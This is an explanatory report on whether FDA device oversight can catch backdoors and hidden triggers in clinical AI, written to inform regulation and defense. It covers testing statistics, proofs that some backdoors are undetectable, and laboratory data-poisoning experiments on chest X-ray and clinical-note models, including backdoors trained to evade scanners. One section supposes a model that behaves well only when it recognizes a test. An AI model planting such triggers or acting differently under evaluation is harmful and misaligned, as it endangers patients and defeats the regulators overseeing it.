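# Can medical device oversight catch hidden conditional behavior in clinical AI?

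## What hidden conditional behavior is and how medical devices are overseen

Clinical AI is software that uses a trained model to help diagnose, treat or monitor patients. In the United States, much of it is legally a medical device, so the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether it may be sold and oversees it afterwards. Some of this software could contain hidden conditional behavior, which is undisclosed behavior that appears only under a certain condition, or trigger. The trigger might be a date, a setting or a detail in an image. Someone may have planted the behavior deliberately, or it may be an unnoticed fault. It is unclear whether the tools that regulators use for medical devices in general would find it.

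The usual way of testing software can miss hidden conditional behavior. In a 2026 discussion paper, quoted in RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (2026), the FDA's device center wrote that software is usually evaluated by testing it at length on "a representative sample of device inputs and outputs". A rare trigger is about as rare in a representative sample as in ordinary hospital work, so the sample may not contain it at all. In that case the device passes, and all its test results are correct.

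Nobody has publicly confirmed a case of planted behavior in clinical AI used for patient care. The evidence is therefore indirect and comes from mathematics, laboratory experiments, the text of the rules, the public safety record and a few incidents in related products.

Suppose a hypothetical device flags collapsed lungs on chest X-rays so that radiologists can look at urgent scans sooner. Five hundred hospitals each send it 40 scans a day, or 20,000 in all. When a certain small mark appears in the corner of the image, the device raises no alert, even if a lung has collapsed. The mark appears by chance in 1 scan in 20,000. That makes about one triggered scan a day across all the hospitals, but only one every 500 days on average at any single hospital. Most of those scans show healthy lungs, so the device is right to raise no alert. When the mark does appear on a scan of a collapsed lung,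 the failure looks like an ordinary miss, because every detector of this type occasionally misses a case.

The rate of 1 in 20,000 applies only when the mark appears by accident. Someone who knows the trigger can add the mark to any scan, and the danger then can't be estimated from how often the mark appears in ordinary work.

The product is fictional, but similar products are on the market. Imaging Technology News' *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth* (2026) describes software that detects and locates suspected abnormalities on chest X-rays. The software is built on a foundation model, a large general-purpose model that developers adapt to narrower tasks.

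### How training produces behavior that nobody wrote

To a computer, an X-ray is a grid of brightness values. The model combines those values, layer after layer, with a second set of numbers called weights, and ends with a score between 0 and 1 for how likely a collapsed lung is. The weights start out random and the early scores are worthless. Developers then feed in scans that doctors have already labeled. After each batch a formula, the loss, turns the gap between score and label into a single number. A common choice is the negative logarithm of the score that the model gave to the correct answer: on a scan that does show a collapse, a score of 0.3 costs 1.20 and a score of 0.9 costs only 0.11. Calculus gives the slope of the loss for each weight, and the training program moves every weight a small step downhill:

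new weight = old weight − (step size × slope of the loss for that weight)

The program repeats this over many thousands of scans until the loss stops falling. Developers then typically freeze the weights and pick a threshold above which the device sends an alert.

The training procedure does not determine what the model will do with an image unlike the ones it trained on. It can also teach the model to rely on a misleading cue. Suppose the corner mark comes from one clinic's equipment, and that clinic happened to supply only scans of healthy patients. Treating the mark as a sign of health lowers the loss, so training shifts the weights in that direction. This may even raise the measured accuracy on test images from the same clinic.

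In an ordinary program, a hidden condition is written as a line such as "if the date is later than this, send no alert", which a reviewer can, at least in principle, find and understand by reading the code. A trained model has no such line. Its response to the corner mark comes from small contributions by a great many weights, most of which also do useful work on normal scans. Anyone who has the file can print every weight, but a reviewer would learn almost nothing from the pages of unlabeled decimals. Kim (2026), in *Rebooting FDA Regulation of Medical AI*, describes learned models as "statistical and not algorithmic constructs" and argues that device law is therefore the wrong framework for medical AI altogether. The difficulty of inspecting weights remains even if one rejects that conclusion.

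But a clinical product always includes conventional code as well as a model. This code loads the image, compares the score with the threshold and sends the alert. People can read a condition hidden in that code, but only if the maker gives them access to it.

### Four origins

The same hidden behavior could arise in a device in four ways, which differ in who knows about it and where a search for it would have to start.

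A **dormant fault** is an unintended error that shows only under particular conditions. The clinic whose mark became a sign of health is one example, and conventional software has many others. The Therac-25, a software-controlled radiation therapy machine, killed patients in the 1980s. Kim attributes the deaths to code that its developers reused from an earlier machine without fully checking whether it suited the new one. The fault could do that harm only in the new machine. Even though no one is hiding a dormant fault, people don't know what to look for.

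A backdoor is hidden conditional behavior that someone planted on purpose, and an **outsider's backdoor** is one planted by someone outside the company. An attacker can plant one through data poisoning, which means tampering with the training data. For example, the attacker adds scans that show a collapsed lung and carry the corner mark but are labeled healthy, and the model learns that association as it would any other. A backdoor can also come from a borrowed model. A maker that starts from someone else's trained weights, as companies building on a foundation model often do, may inherit any backdoor they contain. In both cases the maker is a victim and has every reason to cooperate with a search.

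That changes when **the maker or an insider builds in the function**. The motive might be commercial, as with a lockout that starts when a license lapses, or it might be one employee's grudge. The best-known precedent is Volkswagen's diesel engines, which ran software that detected the laboratory emissions test and applied full pollution controls only during that test. A regulator who relies on the maker's documents and test results will struggle to detect something the maker is hiding. If a single employee is responsible, the rest of the company is still an ally, and its internal checks may work.

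Finally, a **model may have learned in training to act differently when it recognizes a test**, without anyone having planned it. Training rewards good results when somebody measures them. If those occasions have recognizable features, a model that behaves well only when the features are present scores just as high as one that always behaves well. Unlike in the running example, the hidden behavior would then be absent in the laboratory and might be present all day in the hospital. Tests before sale would be nearly useless against it, while observation in use might find it quickly.

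This last origin requires a model that can tell an evaluation from ordinary work, so it is a more pressing worry for large general-purpose models than for a small image classifier. That limits its relevance to medical devices for now. Mesko (2026), in *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices*, found that as of September 2026 the FDA had authorized no device that uses generative AI or a large language model. Such products are in the pipeline, however. Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026), a briefing for the US Congress, notes that in March 2026 the agency gave "breakthrough" status to a generative application from the company RecovryAI that deals directly with patients.

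### Which clinical software counts as a device

The FDA has authority over software only if it meets the legal definition of a device. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 narrowed that definition by excluding administrative software for health care facilities, wellness software unrelated to disease, electronic patient records, and programs that only transfer, store, convert or display certain data. It also excluded some clinical decision support software, which advises a doctor or nurse about an individual patient.

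*Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (Faruq and Deoras, 2026), written for the FDA, sets out four conditions that decision support software must all meet to fall outside device law. The software must not acquire, process or analyze a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test or a pattern from monitoring equipment. It must work with medical information about the patient or with general medical knowledge such as practice guidelines. It must support or give recommendations to a health care professional, and it must let that professional independently review the basis of each recommendation so that they don't have to rely primarily on the software.

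The collapsed-lung detector is a device under the condition about images. For other software, small differences can change how the FDA treats it. A program that takes a radiologist's own findings and drafts a summary with a specific diagnostic recommendation falls under what the FDA calls enforcement discretion, meaning the agency does not intend to apply device requirements to it, provided that only one recommendation is clinically appropriate and the other conditions hold. If the program also analyzes the image to produce the findings, the FDA's full oversight applies. The time frame of a prediction matters too. In an example from Faruq and Deoras, the FDA would leave alone software that predicts a patient's future risk of cardiovascular events from weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test. It would still oversee the same software if it predicted an event within the next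 24 hours, because a clinician in a hurry cannot properly check the prediction.

Software can contain hidden behavior whether or not the FDA reviews it before sale. One program that the FDA does not review recommends a specific antibiotic based on symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotic use. It could contain a trigger as easily as an X-ray reader could. The clinician's judgment is a real safeguard against a glaringly wrong recommendation, but a weaker one against recommendations that are defensible individually and skewed across thousands of cases. Faruq and Deoras also warn of automation bias, the human tendency to over-rely on an automated system's suggestions.

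### From risk class to recall

Device law sorts products into Class I (low risk), Class II (moderate) and Class III (high). According to the FDA's *Overview of Device Regulation*, most Class I devices don't need 510(k) clearance, most Class II devices do, and most Class III devices need premarket approval. The invented detector would probably fall under the FDA product classification database's category for software that identifies or prioritizes time-sensitive images for review. That category is Class II and requires 510(k) clearance.

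To obtain 510(k) clearance, named after a section of the device statute, a maker must show that its product is substantially equivalent to one already legally on the market. The two must have the same intended use, and any differences in technology must not "raise different questions of safety and effectiveness" (FDA wording, reproduced in IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List*, 2026). A new kind of device with low or moderate risk has no such predecessor, so it takes the De Novo route. Once the FDA has granted the request, later makers can cite that device as their point of comparison. Premarket approval is the most demanding of the three routes and requires clinical evidence for the device itself.

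Nearly all clinical AI arrives by 510(k). The FDA's public list of AI-enabled devices, in its version of September 4, 2026, has 1,614 entries with decisions up to June 29. Mesko's breakdown shows how lopsided it is:

| | Devices | Share of the list |
|---|---|---|
| **Route** | | |
| 510(k) clearance | 1,553 | 96% |
| De Novo | 40 | 2% |
| Premarket approval | 21 | 1% |
| **Largest specialties** | | |
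| Radiology | 1,230 | 76% |
| Cardiovascular | 154 | 10% |
| Neurology | 76 | 5% |

The agency authorized 18 such devices in 2016 and 335 in 2025. The true total is higher, since the FDA compiles its list largely by searching public summaries for AI-related terms and describes it as not comprehensive. The FDA also adds some devices late, so counts from earlier versions of the list are lower. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues, 2026) uses a count from early December 2025, while the September 2026 version of the list contains 1,433 decisions from before the end of 2025.

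How much a 510(k) review examines is disputed. The regulation for radiology triage software, as given in FindLaw's *Radiological computer aided triage and notification software*, requires the maker to report its test methods, the characteristics of its data, the accuracy of the algorithm and the statistical uncertainty of the results. Kim's description of 510(k) as a pathway "specifically designed to eliminate requirements for safety and efficacy testing" is therefore too strong for radiology software. The regulation also requires separate analyses for factors such as disease stage and imaging equipment. These could expose a fault tied to one brand of scanner, but they would not expose the corner mark, because nobody would have thought to make it a category.

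The FDA also sends applications back. Carey's *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments* reports the agency's statement that, over several years, it had put on hold every submission it eventually cleared under one product code for computer-aided radiology. The reasons always included deficiencies in performance testing or its results.

Abulibdeh and colleagues make a narrower criticism, about the kind of evidence available for these devices. Of the 1,357 devices they examined, 34 had a link to a registered clinical trial and 3 had a trial that measured outcomes such as death or serious illness. This is a serious gap in the evidence that the devices help patients. It matters less for detecting hidden triggers, because nearly three-quarters of those trials enrolled 500 people or fewer, and a trial on ordinary patients uses the same ordinary inputs as an accuracy test.

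A submission may also contain a change plan, which lists future modifications for the FDA to authorize in advance. Otherwise, oversight is based on the assumption that a product changes little after review. The Congressional Research Service notes that the FDA evaluates a device at one point in time and generally expects a new submission when the device changes. For most software that can connect to the internet, the submission must also address cybersecurity.

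The maker has other duties during and after the review. It must keep a quality system, meaning documented procedures for designing, producing and correcting its products, and must report adverse events involving deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions to the FDA. Both duties depend on somebody noticing that something is wrong. In 2026, the FDA turned down a petition from the company Harrison.ai to exempt several types of radiology software from 510(k) review under certain conditions. Harrison.ai argued that radiologists readily detect safety-relevant changes in such software by looking at the images. The FDA replied that an individual patient's true disease state may not be known until after a wrong output has led to a misdiagnosis. It gave the example of screening mammography, where often only a biopsy can distinguish a true alarm from a false one.

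A collapsed lung is an easier case because a radiologist can usually see it on the scan. The rules also keep a human reader in place. Under the regulation's text, as Innolitics reproduces it, triage software works in parallel with standard care and removes no scan from the reading queue. If the software fails to send an alert, a radiologist still reads the scan, and the harm to the patient is the delay. But a radiologist who finds the collapse an hour late can't tell whether the software missed it because of the corner mark or because of an ordinary error.

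If a defect is found, the usual remedy is a recall, in which the maker removes the product or corrects it where it is. The FDA's *Electric Bed Recall* (2026) describes a recall of a physical product. Medline, the manufacturer, wrote to its customers in October 2026 about beds with risks of fire and entrapment, and the FDA, which had already published an early alert, classed the action as a recall of the most serious type. Correcting software usually means writing a new version, and the maker has to know which behavior to remove.

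## Mathematics: what testing can and cannot rule out

The chance that a test includes a hidden trigger depends on how common the trigger is and how many cases the tester runs. If a trigger appears in a fraction p of all cases, one randomly drawn case lacks it with probability 1 − p, and n independent cases all lack it with probability (1 − p)^n. So:

chance of at least one trigger in n cases = 1 − (1 − p)^n

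The corner mark that silences the invented collapsed-lung detector appears in 1 scan in 20,000. A test on 1,000 scans has about a 5% chance (1 − 0.99995^1,000) of including at least one marked scan. For a 95% chance, the tester needs about 60,000 scans.

The same formula shows how high the true failure rate p might still be after a test of n cases with no failures. By convention, the upper limit is the rate at which such a test would show no failures only 5% of the time, so (1 − p)^n = 0.05. Since ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, taking logarithms gives p ≈ 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons for samples of more than 30, as a reminder that a complication nobody has seen yet may still happen.

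| Test scans | Chance of including the corner mark | Highest failure rate consistent with no failures (95% bound) |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1.5% | 1 in 100 |
| 1,000 | 5% | 1 in 333 |
| 10,000 | 39% | 1 in 3,333 |
| 60,000 | 95% | 1 in 20,000 |

Drug companies use the rule for side effects that did not appear in a trial. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that the rule also works for subgroups, such as one age group. For the subgroup of scans with the corner mark, n is usually zero, and the rule then gives no bound.

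Many real tests are at the top of that table. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (Lin, Jain and colleagues, 2025) covers the public decision summaries of 691 devices that the FDA had cleared by July 2023. Only 323 summaries included a sample size, and the median was 300. The largest sample, 374,160 participants, was big enough that it would almost certainly include the mark. The summaries are short, so the agency may have seen more evidence than they contain.

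The formula also assumes independent cases, and scans from the same hospital aren't independent. Among the 127 summaries that gave a number of test sites, the median was four. If the mark came from a machine at one of the detector's 500 hospitals, a test at four randomly chosen hospitals would have a 0.8% chance of including that hospital, however many scans each one supplied.

### Meeting the trigger without noticing it

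The rule of three applies to tests with no failures, and a diagnostic device always has some. Suppose the 1,000 test scans include 300 collapsed lungs and the detector catches 270 of them. If one of those 270 scans had carried the mark, the detector would have missed 31 collapsed lungs instead of 30. Its measured sensitivity, the share of collapsed lungs it catches, would have dropped from 90% to 89.7%. That drop is much smaller than the margin of error, which with 300 cases is about 3.4 percentage points either way.

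A larger test would do little to solve this, because the mark lowers the detector's true sensitivity across all ordinary patients by only 0.0045 percentage points. The margin of error shrinks with the square root of the number of cases, so reducing it to that size would take about 170 million scans of collapsed lungs. Even then, the tester would have to know what the sensitivity would be without the mark.

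Sorting the misses by some feature of the image works much better, if the tester picks the right feature. A detector with 90% sensitivity would miss the collapse in three marked scans in a row by chance only once in a thousand times. But a tester who sorts by thousands of features will find several equally unlikely coincidences that mean nothing. A tester who already suspects a particular mark can skip the statistics, paste the mark onto ten scans that the device flagged correctly, and see whether the alerts disappear, but it is hard to know which mark to try.

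### Triggers that never occur by accident

An attacker can choose a trigger pattern that no scanner produces. Then p is zero, and a random sample of scans will not contain the trigger, whether it has 60,000 scans or 60 million. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of a US intelligence research program on backdoored models, describes such behavior as dormant during normal testing.

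This limits what the usual pass marks can establish. Accuracy is the share of all answers that are right, and specificity is the share of healthy patients for whom the device correctly raises no alarm. Like sensitivity, they are averages over the cases in the test:

measured sensitivity = (1 − p) × sensitivity on ordinary scans + p × sensitivity on triggered scans

When p is zero, the last term vanishes, so a device that misses every triggered collapse gets the same score as one that misses none. Raising the pass mark from 90% to 99% doesn't change that. A high score is still good evidence about ordinary patients, who make up nearly all patients. But only 24% of the summaries that Lin and colleagues read reported sensitivity, and only 22% reported specificity.

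Testers could also make up strange images instead of sampling real ones, but blind guessing is unlikely to find a trigger. A patch of 10 by 10 pixels, each black or white, can form 2^100 patterns, and trying them all at a million per second would take about 40 quadrillion years. A model may respond to near copies of its trigger, which would shorten the search, but testers would still need some guidance on where to look.

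### A proof that some backdoors cannot be found

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that in some cases no practical method can detect a backdoor, including methods cleverer than sampling and guessing. In the paper's setting, a client hires a company to train a classifier, and the company secretly keeps a key. Anyone with the key can slightly change any input to get the answer they want. The backdoor is undetectable in the following sense. If a tester receives either an honestly trained model or a backdoored one, chosen by coin toss, no efficient method can tell which it is noticeably better than guessing. An efficient method is one whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the model's size.

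The result depends on the tester's access to the model. If the tester can only submit inputs and read outputs, a dishonest trainer can put such a backdoor into any model, and the tester cannot find even one input on which the backdoored model differs from the clean original. The proof assumes that one-way functions exist. These are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse, and most of modern cryptography depends on them.

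If the tester also has the weights and the training data, the proof needs stronger assumptions and covers only certain networks with a single hidden layer, meaning one layer of calculation between input and output. For one type of network, the proof assumes that some problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, are hard to solve. Cryptographers already rely on such problems for encryption meant to withstand quantum computers. For the other type, it assumes that nobody can efficiently find a "planted clique", a group all connected to each other, hidden in a large random network of points. Nobody has proved either assumption, but a tester who could reliably spot these backdoors would refute one of them.

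In *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) have since shown that backdoors can also be undetectable, even with full access to the model, in a class of deep networks with certain limits on their architecture. They cite related results for more ordinary image classifiers.

The attacker in these proofs controls the training. For a medical device, that could be a dishonest maker, a contractor or the supplier of a borrowed model. A regulator can't require a test that detects every possible backdoor in models from these sources, because for some models no efficient test can. Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that anyone who uses a classifier from an untrusted trainer has to accept the risk of a backdoor.

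### Removing a backdoor without finding it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) describes a defense that cleans a model's answers whether or not the model has a backdoor, and compares it to washing hands without first checking them for germs. In a simple example, a calculator's correct dose rises in a straight line with body weight, but someone has planted a wrong answer at exactly 70 kg. The defender asks for the dose at two random weights, say 62 and 81 kg, and uses those answers to work out the dose at 70 kg without asking for it directly. They repeat this with other pairs and take the median. The median is correct because the attacker can corrupt a few chosen inputs but not most of them, or the model would fail an ordinary accuracy test. The method needs only queries, and it works even on backdoors that nobody can detect.

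The correct answers must, however, follow a pattern the defender knows in advance. The proofs cover answers close to a linear function, to a polynomial or to a class called Fourier-heavy functions, which includes shallow decision trees. Some dose calculators might fit one of these classes, but nobody has shown that detecting a collapsed lung from a million pixels does. The basic linear method also multiplies the model's ordinary errors by a factor that grows with the number of inputs, so it would be tolerable for a calculator with three inputs but useless for an image. The paper describes its evidence as preliminary.

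A simpler form of washing adds random noise to the input several times and averages the model's answers. The 2022 paper includes a proof that this can work, but only if the defender knows how large a change the trigger makes. A bold corner mark would survive light noise, and noise heavy enough to hide it would also hide the edge of a collapsed lung.

### Why practical attacks may be easier to find

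A worst-case proof shows what a skilled attacker who controls the training could do, but someone who can only slip mislabeled scans into the training data has far less power. Kaneko (2026) proved in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that a backdoor that enters only through the labels of poisoned data can't have this kind of cryptographic protection. If training on the attacker's labeled examples teaches a model which inputs count as triggers, then the rule can be learned from examples. A defender with the weights and as many labeled examples as the attacker used can repeat the training and recover the rule. If the rule is too hard to learn from examples, the attacker can't install it by poisoning.

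Kaneko tested this on four language models. With a simple secret rule, the backdoored models distinguished triggers from other inputs with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's reconstructions reached 85% to 93%. With a rule designed to be very hard to learn, both the models and the reconstructions stayed at about 50%, no better than guessing. These were not medical models, but the proof doesn't depend on the type of network.

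The result is less reassuring for a regulator who has no examples of inputs known to set off the backdoor. The defender needs such inputs, and Kaneko notes that access to the weights does not by itself provide a representative set. In practice, they come from deliberate attempts to break the model or from an investigation after something has gone wrong. The proof also does not cover an attacker who writes directly into the weights.

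### What inspection adds to testing from outside

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that outside testing should be the minimum in any audit, partly because its results are faithful to how the system would behave in practice. This is an advantage over reading documents, but only if the system behaves the same way with testers as with patients. Volkswagen's engine software, for example, behaved differently in the laboratory than on the road.

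In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) measured how much better an auditor can detect a dishonest developer when given more access to the model. They trained 1,500 small classifiers and simulated a developer who sometimes answered an auditor's query with the model's response to a different input. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the auditor's detector scored about 0.5 when it had only yes-or-no answers, regardless of the number of queries or amount of computing power. Adding the model's raw score and internal calculations raised the average to about 0.7. When the task was to measure a gap in average predictions between two groups of people, extra queries helped more than extra access, because the outputs already contained the needed information.

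An examiner who has the model's weights has more to guide the search for a trigger. Training uses the slope of the loss for each weight. The examiner can instead hold the weights fixed and calculate the slope for each pixel, to see which changes to a scan would lower its score fastest. Repeating this over many scans may turn up one small pattern that suppresses the alert on all of them. Reese and colleagues call this way of working backward trigger inversion and consider it arguably the program's most successful approach, though it takes a lot of computing. Looking for statistical oddities in the weights themselves takes less computing, and it worked best on smaller models when the examiner had other models for comparison. Methods that worked on one type of AI often failed on another, and teams that found a backdoor could not be certain of removing all of it.

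The same tools can help with faults that nobody planted, such as when the model learned to treat the clinic's mark as a sign of health. Reese and colleagues call such learned shortcuts "natural" trojans.

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) adds that auditors need material from outside the model, including training data, source code and records of how the developer built and tested it. With the training data, an examiner can check whether every scan with a certain mark is labeled "healthy", and ask a radiologist to reread those scans. Source code can expose a date condition that no analysis of the weights would find, because the condition isn't in them. Goyal and colleagues recount an earlier exercise in which a team with the weights and training data uncovered a model's hidden objective, while a team limited to queries did not. However,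 a maker that builds on a foundation model may not have the original training data to give an examiner.

Hospital logs add examples of the trigger at work, which Kaneko's defender lacks. They help only if they keep the image as well as the score, and if someone later adds the confirmed diagnosis. They also have to be pooled across hospitals, because the corner mark would rarely appear at any single hospital.

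## Experiments: backdoored medical models and attempts to detect them

Researchers have planted backdoors in medical models many times, always in a laboratory. Most of these experiments report the attack success rate and the area under the curve (AUC). The attack success rate is the share of triggered cases in which the model gives the answer the attacker wanted. The AUC measures performance on ordinary cases. It is the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen patient with the disease higher than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A well-hidden backdoor has a high success rate and barely changes the AUC.

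### Chest X-ray classifiers

An early experiment resembled the invented collapsed-lung detector. In *Explainability Matters* (2021), Nwadike, Miyawaki and colleagues trained a standard image network on a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays, labeled for 14 diseases. They put a small black patch of 1 to 16 pixels on 40% of the training images and relabeled those images as showing only one chosen disease. After training, adding the patch made the model report that disease in nearly every patient who didn't have it. On images without the patch, the model's AUC was between 0.82 and 0.85, compared with 0.85 in control runs that used no patch in training.

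These are the best values from any point in training, so they overstate how well the attack works. In control runs without a patch, the model at its worst reported the chosen disease with high confidence in 27% of the patients who didn't have it, so the patch explains only the rise from 27% to nearly 100%. An attacker who can alter 40% of a maker's training images already has almost full control of the project.

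Later work needed to alter far less training data. Tamang (2026), in *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection in Healthcare Imaging*, started with 4,708 small chest X-rays labeled as pneumonia or healthy, added a patch to the corner of some pneumonia images, and relabeled those as healthy. After training with 1% of the images altered (about 47), the models classified 98.9% of new pneumonia images as healthy when the patch was present. Their accuracy on ordinary images was 86.9%, compared with 86.6% for models trained on clean data. With 10% altered, average accuracy fell to 75.6%, largely because one of the five training runs performed very poorly, and Tamang could not say whether the poisoning caused that.

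The images in this experiment were only 28 by 28 pixels, so a nine-pixel patch covered more than 1% of each. A mark covering the same share of a full-size X-ray would be hard to overlook.

### Models that read text

Lyu, Bi and colleagues (2024), in *BadCLM*, moved from images to written records. They trained four language models on data from 14,068 hospital visits to predict in-hospital death from notes on the first 48 hours in intensive care. In some of the training notes, they inserted a short, meaningless string of letters as the trigger and reversed the recorded outcome. The trigger then produced the wrong prediction in 88% to 91% of cases, depending on the model. On ordinary notes, each backdoored model's AUC was within 0.03 of its clean counterpart's, and one model did slightly better.

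That success rate of about 90% may overstate the trigger's effect when the trigger is meant to turn predicted deaths into survivals. In the test set, 88% of the patients survived, so a program that always predicts survival would be right 88% of the time. The backdoored model was 89.5% accurate on ordinary notes, so it probably misses many deaths even without the trigger, and the results don't include a clean model's success rate for comparison. However, a trigger meant to make the model predict death for patients who survived also succeeded 90% of the time, which a general bias toward predicting survival can't explain.

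Misinformation in training text works without a code word, because a question on the subject triggers the bad answer. *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), published in *Nature Medicine*, describes an experiment in which researchers replaced 1 million of 100 billion training tokens (words or pieces of words), or 0.001%, with vaccine misinformation. Futurism's *Poison the AI Well* quotes the researchers as saying that this took 2,000 fake articles, generated for five dollars, and that harmful content in the model's output rose by 4.8%.

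A rise of 4.8% is a much weaker effect than a trigger that works nine times in ten. But according to NYU Langone, the medical center where part of the team works, the most popular open benchmarks for medical language models could not detect the poisoned ones. For a regulator, this result is more important than the size of the effect. The benchmarks probably failed because they consist mostly of exam questions with a fixed correct answer, whereas the harm was in what the models wrote freely. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II*, a 2026 article on the clinical use of these models, concludes from the experiment that "benchmark performance alone cannot serve as a primary safety signal".

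### How much altered data an attack needs

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that roughly the same number of poisoned documents, about 250, planted a backdoor in every language model they trained from scratch, even though the largest training set was 43 times the size of the smallest. The team, from Anthropic and several partners, trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters (weights) on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. They saw the same pattern in fine-tuning, the shorter second round of training in which a developer adapts an existing model to a narrower task. A percentage such as 0.001% can therefore mislead, because it suggests that a larger training set is safer, since an attacker would need to contribute more to reach the same share.

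None of these were medical models, but the result matters for devices because manufacturers increasingly start from foundation models, which are trained on far more text than anyone could read.

Clean data can even help the attacker. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) had a language model write lists of numbers after instructing it to answer only in German. The lists contained no German. The researchers paired 5,000 of them with requests from a user called Michael and fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model on these examples. The new model never answered in German. When they repeated the training with 100,000 clean examples added, in which other users asked for numbers and the original model replied without the German instruction, the resulting model answered 72% of Michael's ordinary questions in German and none of anyone else's.

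Their explanation is that the poisoned examples alone are ambiguous. The name and the number task always occur together, so training can link German to either one, and linking it to the task takes a smaller change in the weights. The clean examples contain the task without German, which leaves the name as the only explanation. Clarke and colleagues express this as a formula for how much of the behavior the model learns to show when it sees the trigger:

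share learned = 1 / (1 + c/P + c/(a + q × C))

Here P is the number of poisoned examples, C is the number of clean ones, and q runs from 0 to 1 according to how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones. The constants a and c reflect how hard it is for training to link the behavior to the task and to the trigger. With the paper's illustrative values, a = 50 and c = 1,500, the formula gives a rate of 3% for 5,000 poisoned examples alone and 76% when 100,000 closely matching clean ones are added. Adding unrelated clean data (q = 0) makes no difference. Consistent with this, replacing the clean number lists with general instruction data in the experiment brought the rate back to 0%.

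The team also tried this on a small image classifier for handwritten digits. They put a white corner patch on 500 images of the digits 0 to 4 and labeled them all as 7. The patch nearly always made the classifier output 7 for those digits, whether or not the training data also included clean images. Adding 9,000 clean images of the digits 0 to 4 spread the backdoor to digits that had not been poisoned, raising the share of patched 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s classified as 7 from 9.8% to 60.5%.

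So a maker can't clear a batch of scans from an outside clinic, or a new batch used in retraining under a change plan, by training a model on that batch alone and finding nothing wrong. The maker has to check the model trained on the full mix. It is uncertain how far the effect extends to medical products, because the language experiments only fine-tuned two small models. With fewer than about 500 poisoned examples, the main model didn't learn to answer in German, however much clean data the team added.

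### Searching the training data

Tamang's experiment mainly tested detection. It combined two older methods. Both run every training image through the finished model and record the values computed in one of its inner layers. Within each label, such as "healthy", the spectral method finds the direction in which those values vary most and ranks the images by how far out they lie along it. The clustering method splits the images with that label into two groups and flags the smaller group if it contains no more than 35% of them. Without that limit, the method would flag part of every clean data set, since it always produces two groups. Each image's combined score is the average of its rank and its flag.

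Besides the X-rays, Tamang used the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small everyday photographs in ten categories. The AUC in this table measures how well the combined score separates altered training images from clean ones.

| Training images | Share altered | Attack success | Altered images caught by clustering | AUC of combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 1% | 98.9% | 99.6% | 1.000 |
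| | 5% | 99.9% | 99.8% | 0.999 |
| | 10% | 100% | 99.5% | 0.996 |
| Everyday photographs | 1% | 91.7% | 91.6% | 0.968 |
| | 5% | 96.5% | 96.0% | 0.963 |
| | 10% | 97.2% | 0% | 0.545 |

On the X-rays the search worked almost perfectly, and clustering alone accounted for most of its success. With 10% of the photographs altered, both methods failed while the backdoor worked nearly every time. The 35% limit probably explains why clustering failed. If a label originally covers a fraction q of the data and the attacker moves a further fraction p into it, the altered share of that label is p/(q + p). For the photographs this is 0.10/(0.10 + 0.10), or 50%, which is too large a share for clustering to flag. For the X-rays it was 28%. Tamang has no explanation for why the spectral method failed.

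The formula also implies that the clustering method can miss attacks that use a rare disease's label. Suppose 1% of a maker's training scans show a rare disease, and an attacker adds another 1% falsely labeled with it. Half of the scans with that label are now mislabeled, and the method would probably miss them, even though the attacker altered very little of the data. An attack that labels diseased scans as healthy is easier to catch, because healthy scans usually make up a large part of the training set.

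Clustering raised no false alarms on the X-rays when nothing had been altered. On the clean photographs, it wrongly flagged about 3% of the images in two of five training runs and none in the other three, again for unknown reasons.

The search needs the model's weights and the complete training data, which only the maker is likely to have. Tamang did not test attacks designed to evade these methods, and such attacks exist. A backdoor written directly into the weights would leave no altered images in the training data for the search to find.

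### Scanning finished models and checking their answers

Without the training data, an examiner can still try likely triggers on the finished model. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (Lyu, 2025) describes two such scanners for language models. One examines the model's attention, the internal numbers that set how much each word influences how the model interprets the others. In a backdoored model, a trigger word draws most of the attention, which is normally spread across many words. The other adds a large set of candidate words to ordinary text and uses only the model's output scores. A small classifier then determines whether the pattern of scores more closely resembles that of a clean model or a backdoored one.

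The attention scanner needs access to the inside of the model. The score scanner needs less access, but if a device shows only "alert" or "no alert", the maker would have to provide the scores. Trying candidate words also works badly if the trigger isn't a word but, for example, a style of writing or a type of sentence.

Lyu's dissertation also describes a way to train backdoored models that strengthens the trigger's influence on attention in selected parts of the model while the usual measurements of attention look normal. *BadCLM* used an attack of the same family to backdoor its mortality predictors. Relying on a known scanner is therefore risky, because someone who controls the training can test backdoors against any published scanner before handing over the model.

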